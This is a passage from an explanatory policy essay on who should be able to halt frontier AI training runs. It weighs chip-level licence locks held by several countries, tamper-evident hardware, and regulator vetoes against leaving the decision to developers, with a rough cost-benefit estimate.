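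Splitting the keys among countries offers little protection if one government can bypass them all. Nvidia signs the firmware for its chips and is subject to US government orders. If the licence check were in firmware, the US could order a new version that ignored the other countries' keys, although chip owners might refuse to install it. To prevent this, the check would have to be built into the chip's circuitry, or the other countries would need some control over firmware updates too.

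Buyers would also want to see how the lock works. Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source designs such as OpenTitan or Caliptra for the security core of the guarantee processor. Anyone can study these designs for hidden functions, but a buyer still needs someone to take apart a random sample of finished chips to check that the factory followed the design.

Ansari also proposes a more modest aim, which is for chips to show inspectors that somebody has tampered with them, rather than to resist every attack. The IAEA uses seals on nuclear material in roughly the same way. Governments would then decide how to respond. This system could work without a remote off-switch, so there would be no shutdown key to steal or abuse. But it would be slower, and a developer might finish its run before governments agreed on what to do.

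### Leaving the decision to the developer

All these dangers have to be compared with those of the present arrangement, in which a developer with its own chips decides alone.

The strongest argument for leaving the decision to the developer is that it knows far more about its run than any outsider. OpenAI found the problems behind its two halts in 2026 through its own monitoring, and it stopped without being ordered to. If several developers decide independently, one official's bad judgement can't halt the whole field, and there is no master key to steal. Courts can punish a developer that causes harm. But a lock installed by a careful government would pass to later governments, whatever their aims.

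The strongest case for a veto is that the public would suffer most of the harm from a disaster but has no say in the decision, while developers judge their own runs under competitive pressure. The danger grows with several developers, because any one of them can go ahead alone. Five such developers are like the five key-holders in the earlier example under the rule that required only one signature, which let through 41% of dangerous runs. Punishing a developer afterwards cannot make up for harm that exceeds the value of everything it owns. A regulator can also correct a mistaken refusal at the next application, but nobody can recall weights once thieves have copied them.

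Suppose a veto mistakenly stops one safe run in 20, and each mistake costs society $10 billion. The average cost is then $0.5 billion per safe run. If the veto guards against a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, it is worth having when it lowers the chance of that disaster by more than about one in 2,000 per run. Many people who worry about frontier AI would expect a much larger reduction. But this calculation leaves out abuse of the veto. A government that used control of computing power to entrench itself could also do enormous damage, which might be as hard to reverse as the release of a dangerous model. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either risk, and much of the disagreement about vetoes is over which risk people fear more.
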